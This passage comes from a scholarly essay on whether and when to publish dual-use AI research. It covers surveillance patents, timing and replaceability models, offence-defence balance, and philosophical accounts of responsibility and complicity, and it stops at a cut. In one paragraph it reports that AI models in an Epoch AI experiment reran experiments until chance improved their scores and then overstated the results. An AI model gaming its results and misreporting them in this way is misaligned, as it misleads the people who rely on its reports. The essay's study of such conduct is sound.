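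The word list makes this result harder to interpret. It includes "surveillance" and "prison", but also "face", "hand", "office", "ad" and "security". The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often meant computer memory. But a patent for unlocking a phone by looking at it would still count, and a simple search for "hand" would also find "on the other hand". A paper qualifies if just one such patent cites it, so papers cited by many patents have more chances to qualify. However, the papers' titles also changed, from words such as "shape" and "edge" in the 1990s to "person" and "action" in the 2010s. The field clearly turned towards analysing people, but the evidence that it turned towards state surveillance is weaker.

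Acharya and colleagues estimated that only 5.5% of computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or about 14,000 out of 260,000, addressed surveillance tasks. They counted English-language papers of every kind, whether or not a patent cited them, and included only six tasks, such as face recognition and crowd counting. They left out general methods like removing noise from images, which can improve wedding photos as well as surveillance footage. Despite appearing incompatible, this estimate and the previous one can both be roughly right, because many papers that aren't about surveillance contain something useful for it.

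A citation in a patent shows that a paper was relevant to an invention someone wanted to protect legally. Over 99% of the links between papers and patents that Kalluri and colleagues used were correct in a manual check, although the method missed about a fifth of the real ones. But a patent doesn't show that anyone built the invention, that it works or that a police force bought it. The inventors may not have needed the paper either, because patents also cite work as background or to explain how the invention differs from it. The absence of a patent proves little, since armies and companies can use software without patenting it.

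Researchers can better assess how their work might be used by reading patents than by counting them. One patent in the hand-read sample describes automated patrols of the border between the United States and Mexico, which is good evidence that somebody has a motive for that use. Patents typically appear three or four years after the paper, so they can help a researcher assess the nearest earlier work but not a new result.

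### How well researchers foresee misuse

In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analysed a sample of these statements. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, labour and the environment, and the statements varied in how specific and certain they were. The organisers reviewed the requirement after a year and, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), reported that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility.

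Such statements record what researchers worry about, but not how well they predict. Measuring their foresight would require comparing the 2020 statements with how people have since used the papers.

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed people working on language technology for *Thorny Roses* (2023). Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse. Respondents readily named possible harms, including manipulation, oppression, surveillance and fraud. More than 200 others started the survey but didn't finish it. People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish, so researchers in the field may pay less attention to it than these figures suggest.

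Kaffee and colleagues turned the answers into a checklist. It includes four questions about whether the work can be used for surveillance, for military purposes, to oppress people or to manipulate them. These questions are useful to someone who has never considered such uses. But they cover only whether a use is possible, and for a good language model the answer to all four is yes. The checklist has no questions about who would use the work in these ways or what else they would need, though these factors separate serious risks from remote ones.

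Misuse should be easiest to foresee when the work is itself a means of attack. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Security professionals use such agents to test defences, but criminals could use them against anyone. Only 57% of the papers mentioned this dual use. A concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers, appeared in 15%, or 33% if generic security advice counts, but 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself.

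The audit measures what authors reported, and some may have done more than they wrote. Many did not say whether their code was available, and a few of those may have withheld it on purpose. Withholding cannot explain every case, since 39% of the papers released their code. Among the 31 papers whose authors did recognise dual use, 77% still reported no concrete countermeasure, which suggests that most researchers who notice a danger do little about it.

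An agent of this kind becomes more capable when someone swaps in a better language model, without any change to the published code. Happe and Cito also found that only two of the 54 papers noted that this would make the agent more dangerous if misused.

### Which uses are foreseeable from a paper

Researchers can usually foresee that people will apply the same function to different targets. An algorithm that tracks shoppers in a supermarket can also track demonstrators in a square. The test data often shows this even when the text doesn't mention it. Kalluri and colleagues describe a paper on classifying objects that never mentions humans, although tiny print in its first figure lists "person" and "person sitting" among the objects. Myra Cheng, one of the team, told 404 Media in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this habit makes it easier to separate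 a method from its consequences for people.

Researchers can foresee a type of use much more easily than the particular user and occasion. Garcia and Katirai discuss research, funded by a NATO programme, on finding buried landmines from the air. Villagers need the mines gone so that they can farm, but an army could use the same technique to clear a route for an attack. Anyone who reads the papers can foresee that type of use, but not which army might try it, or in which war.

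General-purpose methods are even harder to assess, because they are used in fields their inventors know nothing about. Acharya and colleagues cite an influential 2019 paper on person re-identification, which suggested that most of the progress had come from general improvements in training neural networks rather than from work on re-identification itself. More recently, according to Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, techniques that made language models successful have spread to video analysis, producing systems that handle both images and ordinary language. Researchers who developed those techniques for text could hardly have named a surveillance company as a likely user. They could have foreseen only that a widely useful method would have some harmful uses, which is too vague to guide a decision about one paper.

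Some uses become foreseeable only later, when the law or the technology changes. Someone who studied how to match people by their clothing before any city had restricted facial recognition had little reason to expect a product like Track. After the restrictions, demand for a substitute was easy to predict. Better AI also reduces what else a user needs to apply the work, particularly skills. The armed cell in Yemen that used Claude Code in place of software engineers would have looked much less capable a few years earlier. If a researcher dismisses a group only because it lacks programmers, the researcher should reconsider that judgment before each release.

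## Estimating how much difference publication makes

The group with the person-tracking algorithm now knows who would probably use it, but not what would happen if it went unpublished. If another group published something equally good a month later, police forces would start following people by their clothing at almost the same time either way. The counterfactual difference a contribution makes is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This is small when the contribution is highly replaceable, meaning that someone else would soon have made it.

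Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, left Google in May 2023. He told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things, and said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Prakash 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*).

Whether a small difference excuses anyone is a separate moral question. The remark that somebody else would have done it is incomplete as a factual claim, because it leaves out how much later. In a December 2025 interview, described in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025), Hinton said that things would have been delayed a lot without Newton or Einstein, but that without him they "might have been delayed a week or two". A commenter in *Geoff Hinton quits Google*, a thread on the forum LessWrong,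 had earlier taken the opposite view, that Hinton is one of the few people who can't use this excuse.

Nobody can know for certain whether others would have done Hinton's work without him. Many people built modern AI, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with two of them, which suggests that others might have. But he began working on neural networks in 1972, four decades before Google bought his company, and probably far fewer people could have replaced him in the early years than later on.

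### A model of timing

Withholding a result usually delays its use and seldom prevents it. A researcher can therefore ask how far publication would bring forward the good uses and how far it would bring forward the bad ones. The model below is an original illustration, not a result from the literature:

net value = *b* × *t*(*b*) − *h* × *t*(*h*) + *D*

Here *b* is the good that people do with the result in a year, and *h* is the harm, in the same units. Publication brings the good uses forward by *t*(*b*) years and the harmful ones by *t*(*h*) years. *D* is the harm that publication prevents by helping people build defences.

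Suppose that *b* is 10, *h* is 30, publication brings the good uses forward by two years, and nobody builds any defences. The benefit is then 10 × 2 = 20, and the harm equals it when *t*(*h*) is two-thirds of a year, or eight months. Publishing therefore does more good than harm if the state would have reached the result alone three months later, but more harm than good if it would have taken the state another 18 months, even though the paper and the state's intentions are the same in both cases.

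| What would happen without publication | *t*(*b*) | *t*(*h*) | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The state gets the result alone after 3 months | 2 years | 3 months | 20 | 7.5 | +12.5 |
| The state gets the result alone after 18 months | 2 years | 18 months | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Another group publishes it after 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 | 7.5 | −5 |

The last row is the case people usually mean when they say that somebody else would have done it. If a rival group is about to publish, the good users and the state both gain only three months from earlier publication. The decision matters less, but publishing is still the worse choice, because the rival's paper would have supplied most of the benefit as well as most of the harm. Anyone who disclaims the harm because a rival would have published anyway should discount the benefit in the same way.

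Researchers rarely know *t*(*h*) with any confidence. In this example, someone who thinks the state is either three months or 18 months behind would have to be at least two-thirds sure it is three months for publishing to break even. Defences could also make publishing worthwhile in the 18-month case, but only if they prevented more than 25 units of harm, which is ten months' worth.

*b* and *h* are even harder to know, but if there are no defences, only their ratio matters. If a year of bad use does three times as much harm as a year of good use does good, publication does more good than harm only if it brings the good uses forward by more than three times as long as the bad ones. With several harmful users, the researcher adds up *h* × *t*(*h*) for each. If sophisticated adversaries would wait about a year for a substitute, as Commey assumes, they would be past the eight-month break-even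 point.

The model doesn't count harm that outlasts the head start. A government that gets a tracking system in time to break up a protest movement might stay in power for decades because of it, even if it would otherwise have had the same system a year later.

### What helps attackers and what helps defenders

The framework in Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) helps estimate both *t*(*h*) and *D*. They ask whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent the misuse. They call this the offence-defence balance of knowledge, adapting a term that scholars of international relations use for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out other effects, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper that does badly on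 this measure may still be worth publishing.

An attacker, meaning anyone who would misuse the work, gains little from a paper if they would otherwise have discovered the knowledge themselves, learned it from another attacker or read it in someone else's paper. They also have to be able to apply the research, which depends on whether they read and understand it and how much they must add to it. Defensive knowledge is sometimes useful for attack too, as when a description of a detector shows people how to evade it.

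Publication therefore makes the most difference to actors who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A strong state may not need the paper, but this depends on the kind of knowledge. If only a handful of scientists in the world could have had the idea, even the most capable state gains by reading about it. Code mainly helps less capable actors, since a capable one can rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. A strong state is therefore likely to benefit mainly from the original insight, which is the part that authors are least likely to leave out.

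Defenders benefit if the publication tells them something they would not have found out otherwise, and if it brings more people to work on the problem. But they also need an effective solution that enough people can adopt at a reasonable cost. No such solution exists for nuclear weapons. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities and hardly more able to protect them, because centrifuge designs don't help anyone build better bunkers. Locks are a less extreme case. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which owners all over the world would have had to do by hand.

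When the attacker is a government, its targets may have to defend themselves. A religious minority that the police track with cameras probably has few engineers, and it can't make the police install a countermeasure. Publication may still help by showing journalists and courts what the police can do, but *D* will often be small.

Shevlane and Dafoe make one recommendation that conflicts with the timing model. They think researchers should ignore the possibility that another group will publish the same result and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose three groups have the same dangerous result, and each publishes because it expects the others to. Their predictions come true only because all three groups act on them. If all three held back, the state would have to wait for the result.

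One group can't decide for the whole field, so if the other two are certain to publish, holding back prevents nothing. Their question is most useful when the rivals are few, face the same choice and can talk to one another. In other cases it seems better to forecast what the rivals will do. The recommendation also doesn't apply to an attacker's own discoveries, which no publication norm can stop.

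### Why software-security norms may not carry over to AI

People who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait a while and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this often improves security because the maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Also, attackers might well have found the flaw by themselves, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

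AI researchers borrowed these ideas in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and reviews. A University of Washington team took a more open approach with Grover, a model it had designed to write fake news. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own version, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that secrecy was poor protection.

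Shevlane and Dafoe reply that misuse of AI often exploits how people live rather than a mistake in code. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. They succeeded because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can remove. A program that detects fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring ordinary calls and sometimes flagging real ones. Attackers can also use a detector to select the fakes it misses. When the Grover team filtered out the fake articles that their detector caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest unless they retrained it on many of them.

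Even when defence is possible, publication may add little to it. The defenders of an online platform are often large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and might have made the same discovery without help. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude, tentatively, that publishing AI research does more to enable misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on examples and don't count how many papers fall on each side.

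More recent evidence suggests that publication doesn't automatically lead to defences, even in the part of AI closest to software security. Happe and Cito audited papers on AI hacking agents and found that few contained a concrete countermeasure. The audit did not measure whether other people built defences after reading the papers. Still, a researcher who expects *D* to be large should be able to say who will build the defence and who will install it.

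Judging a paper only by what its method can do today can also make *t*(*h*) look too small. Some critics of OpenAI's caution said that GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because nobody could control what it wrote about. Within the year, other researchers had published models that could write text to fit a given title. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend assessing the family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to.

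### Evidence on replaceability

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced within days of each other that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, holds that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced its proof first, and Anthropic then released its own paper, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The companies' models reached the result independently, according to Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, a news story in the Russian science magazine N + 1. If either company had kept its proof secret, the other would still have made the result public that week.

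Two computer scientists also posted simpler proofs within days. They were following up the published work, so their speed is evidence of how quickly experts can absorb an idea, not of how soon they would have had it themselves. In an older example from Shevlane and Dafoe, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released it to prove that a malicious actor could do so. The same limit applies, because the students had OpenAI's description to follow, and people who can rebuild a model from a paper far outnumber those who could have come up with its ideas.

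Counting simultaneous discoveries can overstate or understate how often someone else would soon have made the same discovery. Simultaneous discoveries are easier to notice because there are two papers to compare, whereas a discovery that nobody else was close to making produces only one. But publication also often makes rivals abandon nearly finished work, and the count misses those cases.

There is also some evidence that holding back can cause real delay. Douglas points to influenza researchers' voluntary pause in 2012, which delayed work on more transmissible H5N1 bird flu by up to a year. The researchers paused together, so this is weaker evidence about what one researcher can do alone.

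Rivals may also depend on the work of the people they could supposedly replace. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that if American AI companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models whose outputs they could use to train their own. Hinton told Lazarus in a *Spectator* interview that China would not pause if the West did. Both claims could be true, since a country can refuse to pause and still make slower progress.

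A state may be only three months behind the published research because it reads that research. Its present lag is then a poor guide to *t*(*h*), the time it would need by itself, which might be closer to 18 months. A researcher should look for signs of independent work, such as original papers by the state's own laboratories.

Researchers can also find out how many groups have published the previous step and when the last missing ingredient became available. If that ingredient has been around for ten years and nobody has used it, other groups may not be close to the same result. Person re-identification is a crowded field, so a small improvement in accuracy is easily replaced by another group's work. The first method to work at night would probably be harder to replace.

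### What AI-generated research changes

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. For a researcher with an unpublished proof, *t*(*b*) and *t*(*h*) may both have shrunk to the time it takes someone to give the problem to a good model. But as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out, the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. So replaceability has risen very unevenly, and a researcher can't easily tell in advance which problems AI can solve.

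A more direct test of replaceability would be to hide a discovery from someone and see whether they make it too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The hidden discovery was a recent method of training language models, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models that had never seen the paper on this method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

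Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's method achieved, on a generous reading, 35% of the human method's gain, but it ran much more slowly, and adjusting for speed reduced the figure to 15%. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and their reports then overstated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still did not fully solve the task, so knowing about an idea did not guarantee that a model could make it work.

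The experiment covers only one discovery, and models are improving so quickly that such results become outdated within months. It also tested AI working alone, whereas a state or a large company would combine AI with its own experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude can now handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts in AI research. If so, small improvements are becoming easier to replace than new directions. Epoch AI's result is a reason for caution about this claim, because the models missed the hidden method even though it was a single new training technique, not a new paradigm.

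AI has changed how people apply published ideas more clearly than how they discover new ones. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a standard test of programming, and that most people its author meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI. This help with applying ideas moves weaker actors, such as the armed cell in Yemen, into the Goldilocks zone, so publication matters more to them. Publication may matter less to the strongest actors if AI also helps them make the discovery on their own.

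A researcher can run a small-scale version of Epoch AI's experiment by giving a widely available model the problem without the solution. If the model finds the answer in an afternoon, withholding the paper will achieve very little. If the model fails, that is weaker evidence that withholding would make a difference, since a state may have better models and work on the problem for longer. The problem description should not reveal the idea to whoever runs the model.

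### When small delays accumulate

Even someone who can delay a result by only a few weeks may have more influence than it seems. Douglas suggests that slight delays could have large cumulative effects, because later discoveries build on earlier ones and one late result can hold up work in several other areas. But he says he isn't qualified to judge the empirical claims about how much difference individual scientists make.

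Publication delays accumulate only when each project is waiting for the previous result. If ten results each require the one before, and each team waits two weeks before publishing, the last result arrives 20 weeks late. If the results are independent, each is only two weeks late. A team that is still waiting for equipment when the delayed paper appears loses no time.

Forecasts about AI companies include examples of both kinds. They concern restraint in building and using models, not in publishing, but the arithmetic is similar. In late 2026 Anthropic decided to delay a large training run by six weeks and, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other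 research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If the 14-day wait applied to every new model, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that repeated 14-day waits would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days, and repeated 60-day waits by 126. The delays accumulate because each model helps to build the next, but the total is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither is independent evidence for the other, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain.

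Delays to good uses, including vaccines and security patches, also add up, so the argument doesn't always favour holding back. The value of a delay depends on what other people do with the time. Douglas notes that a delay of months or years could allow time for new regulations or defences. Holding back a tracking algorithm for three months could matter a great deal if a court is about to rule on whether the police may use such systems, but very little if nobody is preparing a response.

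## Responsibility for harm that other people choose to do

Suppose the group publishes its person-tracking algorithm, intending it for hospitals, and two years later a security ministry uses it to find and arrest people who went to a protest. The ministry's officials know what they are doing and freely choose to do it, so they are clearly responsible for the arrests. It is harder to say whether the group is also responsible.

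### When someone else makes the final choice

On one common view, another person's free and informed choice breaks the chain of responsibility between an earlier act and a later harm. If a chemistry teacher's former pupil poisons a relative, the pupil is the murderer and the teacher has done nothing wrong, although the lessons helped to cause the death. This view takes the pupil seriously as someone who makes decisions. It also keeps responsibility within tolerable limits, since hardly anybody could teach, sell or publish anything if they had to answer for everything that others later did with it.

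Arms sales count against this view. Manufacturers sometimes point out that they don't intend anyone to misuse their weapons and aren't directly responsible when it happens. Douglas thinks these facts may weaken their duty to consider likely uses, but that most people still believe they have one. The militia's free choice doesn't excuse a dealer who sells it rifles on its way to a massacre, because the dealer, unlike the chemistry teacher, could see what the customer was going to do.

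The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), proposes a test along these lines. A person is responsible for what someone else goes on to do if, at the time of acting:

1. they can reasonably foresee that the other person will bring about the harm, and
2. their own act gives that person the means or the opportunity.

A person who is responsible in this sense must take the harm into account beforehand and justify themselves afterwards, but the act may still be permissible. A bartender can foresee that over the years some customer will almost certainly drive home drunk and hurt somebody, so both conditions hold, but few people think tending bar is wrong. In another of Uniacke's examples, someone refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, knowing that they will torture a hostage. The refusal doesn't give the Gestapo the means to torture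 anyone, so the second condition fails. A researcher who publishes a method does supply a means, and Uniacke thinks this creates a stronger duty to prevent the harm than a bystander would have.

The philosopher Blomberg attacks the idea of a broken chain more directly, by comparing two murders. In one, a man shoots his victim. In the other, he brings about the death through a second man, who acts freely. Blomberg argues that this difference does not in itself make the first man less to blame. The second man is presumably fully to blame as well, so blame is not a fixed amount that the two men divide, and the guilt of a ministry's officials does not rule out guilt in others. But in both cases the first man wants the victim dead, and dual-use researchers normally have no such aim.

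### Intending harm and foreseeing it

Many people think it is worse to aim at a harm than to foresee it as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence, turns this thought into a rule. As Uniacke states it, someone may cause a bad effect that it would be wrong to intend if four conditions hold:

1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
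2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes directly from the act and not by way of the bad effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

One way to tell whether someone intends an effect is to ask whether their plan would still succeed without it. Suppose a driver whose brakes have failed swerves to avoid some children and hits a pedestrian. The swerve would still have saved the children if the pedestrian had jumped clear, so the driver did not intend the injury. But someone who uses a bystander as a human shield needs the bystander to be in the line of fire for the plan to work.

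The tracking group passes this test easily, because its plan would be complete even if no ministry ever used the algorithm. But nearly every dual-use researcher passes it too, so the distinction soon stops helping. These researchers usually satisfy the doctrine's first three conditions without effort, and the fourth requires them to weigh the good against the harm, which they had to do anyway. Uniacke also points out that the doctrine usually deals with side effects that are direct and almost certain, whereas misuse is indirect and hard to predict.

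The doctrine also requires anyone who could achieve the good effect without the bad one to do so. The driver should sound the horn, for instance. A group fails this requirement, however good its intentions, if it posts its algorithm online when it could have supplied it to hospitals under contract at little extra cost.

In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, Forge rejects what the philosopher John Mackie called the "straight rule", the idea that people are responsible only for what they intend. On Forge's "wide view", scientists are also responsible for what they foresee and for what they should have foreseen. He compares them to a railway guard. If a train leaves with a carriage door open and an accident results, a passenger who failed to notice the door is not to blame, but the guard is, because checking the doors is the guard's job. Forge thinks scientists have a similar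 duty because their work affects people so profoundly.

He also suggests that researchers whose work has a known harmful use try to justify the project as if that use were its main purpose, and then offer the good use as a reason not to abandon it. Only good uses that prevent harm count, so finding lost dementia patients would qualify but helping shops arrange their shelves would not. This standard is severe and, like his argument against weapons research, assumes that people have no duty to prevent harm.

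### George and the keener rival

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which the purpose of the research is clear. The University of Notre Dame course page *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* retells it. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he is opposed to chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. He says the job will go instead to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

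A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on people's welfare, seems bound to tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later.

Some utilitarians try to avoid this answer by pointing to side effects, which Jonathan Glover examined in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A scientist who turns down weapons work might do something more useful instead, which a less scrupulous rival would be unlikely to do. Refusing on principle might also make the field slightly less respectable. A scientist who accepts the job and deliberately works slowly will have to deceive colleagues every day, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere or to keep any self-respect. Glover thinks such effects usually, but not always, give good reason to refuse. If the scientist has a large family, no influence and no other prospects,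 taking the job may have better consequences overall.

Williams, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, suspects that people who rely on side effects are looking for a consequentialist argument to support a feeling that has other roots. His own objection is to what Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of lecture notes, calls negative responsibility, the utilitarian view that people are responsible for what they fail to prevent, including what others do. On this view, if George refuses the job, he is responsible for what a more enthusiastic rival does in it. What George should do with his working life then depends on who else has applied, and he may have to make weapons he opposes because somebody else would make them faster. Williams thinks this destroys George's integrity, by which he means acting from the convictions and motives that are most deeply one's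 own.

Glover replies that George would be keeping his hands clean to the detriment of other people. He calls the thought behind such refusals the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Nobel lecture in which the Russian novelist said that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. To show what is wrong with this attitude, Glover retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and an angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave a beggar, her only good deed. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it snaps.

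Williams answers that the charge of self-indulgence concerns motives and fits only some refusals. A man who sacrifices everything for love of Isolde is not self-indulgent, but one who does so because he likes to think of himself as a great Tristan is. Utilitarians can have the same fault if they care more about being benefactors than about the people they benefit. If George refuses because he is horrified by what poison gas does to people, he is thinking about its victims rather than himself. Williams adds that "not through me" does not express any particular motive, since a person might refuse out of fear, pride or horror at the act.

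This is a good answer to the charge of self-indulgence, but it doesn't show that George is right, because a rival who sincerely believed in chemical weapons would have integrity too. Glover says that people can admire someone's character and still think the decision mistaken. Williams doubts that judgments of character and decision can be separated so neatly. If it is good that some people have George's convictions, and those convictions would lead them to refuse, then calling the refusal a mistake can't mean that they should learn to decide differently.

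How much others would lose also matters. In Williams's companion case, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot 20 captives, and they offer to free the rest if a foreign visitor will shoot one. If the visitor refuses, 19 more people die. George's refusal deprives his family of an income, but the harm to anyone else depends on how quickly a rival would work, which he can only guess. He seems entitled to refuse, while the visitor's case for refusing is much weaker.

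### Glover on making no difference

The argument "If I don't do it, someone else will" would excuse a great deal if it were sound. Glover notes that somebody could always be found to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen. He distinguishes the claim that one person's act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none, which people often confuse.

To test the first claim, he imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one. The villagers go just as hungry, yet the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). Derek Parfit later described a grimmer version, which the New Statesman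 (2025) recounts. A thousand torturers each press a button that turns up a thousand instruments by one imperceptible step. Together, these presses leave a thousand victims in severe pain.

Under what Glover calls the principle of divisibility, where harm is a matter of degree, each person has caused a fraction of it, even if nobody could detect that fraction alone. Suppose that 50 papers each improve person-tracking too slightly for anyone to notice, and that together they let a ministry arrest 200 protesters it would have missed. Each paper then accounts for a fiftieth of the harm, or four arrests. Researchers can't escape responsibility by saying that their own improvement was only a fraction of a percentage point.

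The principle doesn't help against the second claim. If another group would have published the same paper, the ministry would have found the same 200 people. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help either, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every qualified chemist took a weapons job that an equally qualified chemist would otherwise have taken, there would be just as many weapons. Glover considers versions of the question that leave out some facts about what others will do, but he thinks following them can lead to disastrous choices. For example, a country that disarmed because it would be good if every country did might be the only one to disarm.

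This leaves Glover with side effects, including the often overlooked one he calls a spiral, in which behaviour spreads from person to person. For example, a few people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, and the price collapses. One refusal to do weapons research might likewise make the next one easier. But Glover admits that it is hard to tell when a spiral will start, and that other effects may outweigh it. So for a consequentialist, a true claim that "someone else will" is sometimes a good excuse.

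### Complicity without making a difference

Complicity is blameworthy contribution to a wrong that another agent chooses and carries out. The philosopher Christopher Kutz's theory of complicity gives no weight to whether someone else would have made the same contribution. His Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), makes people accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference" they make. For Kutz, to participate is to do one's own part as part of something a group does together. If one friend buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese, both are participating in the picnic. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), Kutz applies this to the bombing of Dresden and holds everyone who took part in the raid accountable for the firestorm, without needing to show whose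 bombs made it worse.

George therefore can't use his rival as an excuse. If he joins the laboratory, he takes part in making chemical weapons, even if he works slowly. Kutz comes to the same conclusion about Miriam, a university researcher with pacifist leanings. The US Defense Department pays for her research, and the military will probably use the results in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that what she does there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

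Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too heavily on psychology. People are good at describing their jobs in ways that leave out the unpleasant part, and some come to believe the description. If complicity depends on their state of mind, the people best at deceiving themselves won't count as complicit. She would ask instead whether Miriam's account of her work is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution she works in. If it isn't, Miriam is complicit whether or not she believes it.

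Even with this change, the theory is mainly about people who belong to a group, and many dual-use researchers have never met the people who misuse their work. Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) offers a broader account, drawing partly on experience of providing emergency medical care in war zones. Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together, whom Lepora and Goodin call co-principals, are doing something worse. People whose involvement could not have had any effect are not complicit. An accomplice need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or join in any common action. It is enough that they knew, or could and should have known, that they might be contributing to something wrong.

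Extracts posted by the blogger georgia15 show that the book makes blame a function of four things. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula as:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- CB is how much the accomplice is to blame for being complicit.
- BF is how bad the main wrong is.
- RF is how responsible the accomplice is for contributing. It is zero if they did not act voluntarily, or if they could not have known that they were contributing or that the act they contributed to was wrong.
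- CF is the size of the contribution. It depends on how essential the contribution was, how close it was to the harm, whether it was reversible and what part the accomplice had in the planning.
- SP is how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Replaceability affects the contribution factor (CF), but a replaceable contribution can still count. Lepora and Goodin call a back-up assassin's contribution potentially essential, because it is unnecessary if the first assassin hits the target but would have been necessary if the first had missed. Similarly, a paper that a rival would probably have matched might still have been needed, because the rival could have failed. This seems more accurate than treating such a paper as harmless or ignoring the rival.

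The second half of the formula is less convincing. Read literally, it adds the same amount of blame for sharing a purpose whether the wrong is petty or monstrous. It would also assign blame to people who approve of a wrong but do nothing to help, although they don't count as complicit elsewhere in the theory. The factors have no units, so the formula is better for comparing cases than for measuring blame.

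The result is also only provisional, because it doesn't yet count any good that the contribution does. An aid agency might have to let a warlord take some of its food to feed people who are starving. Lepora and Goodin think this can be the right thing to do while still being wrong in itself. A researcher deciding what to do needs to weigh the good as well as the wrong. A review of *Complicity and Moral Accountability* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people facing such a choice want to know whether it would be justified, not merely whether they would have an excuse.

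### Three researchers

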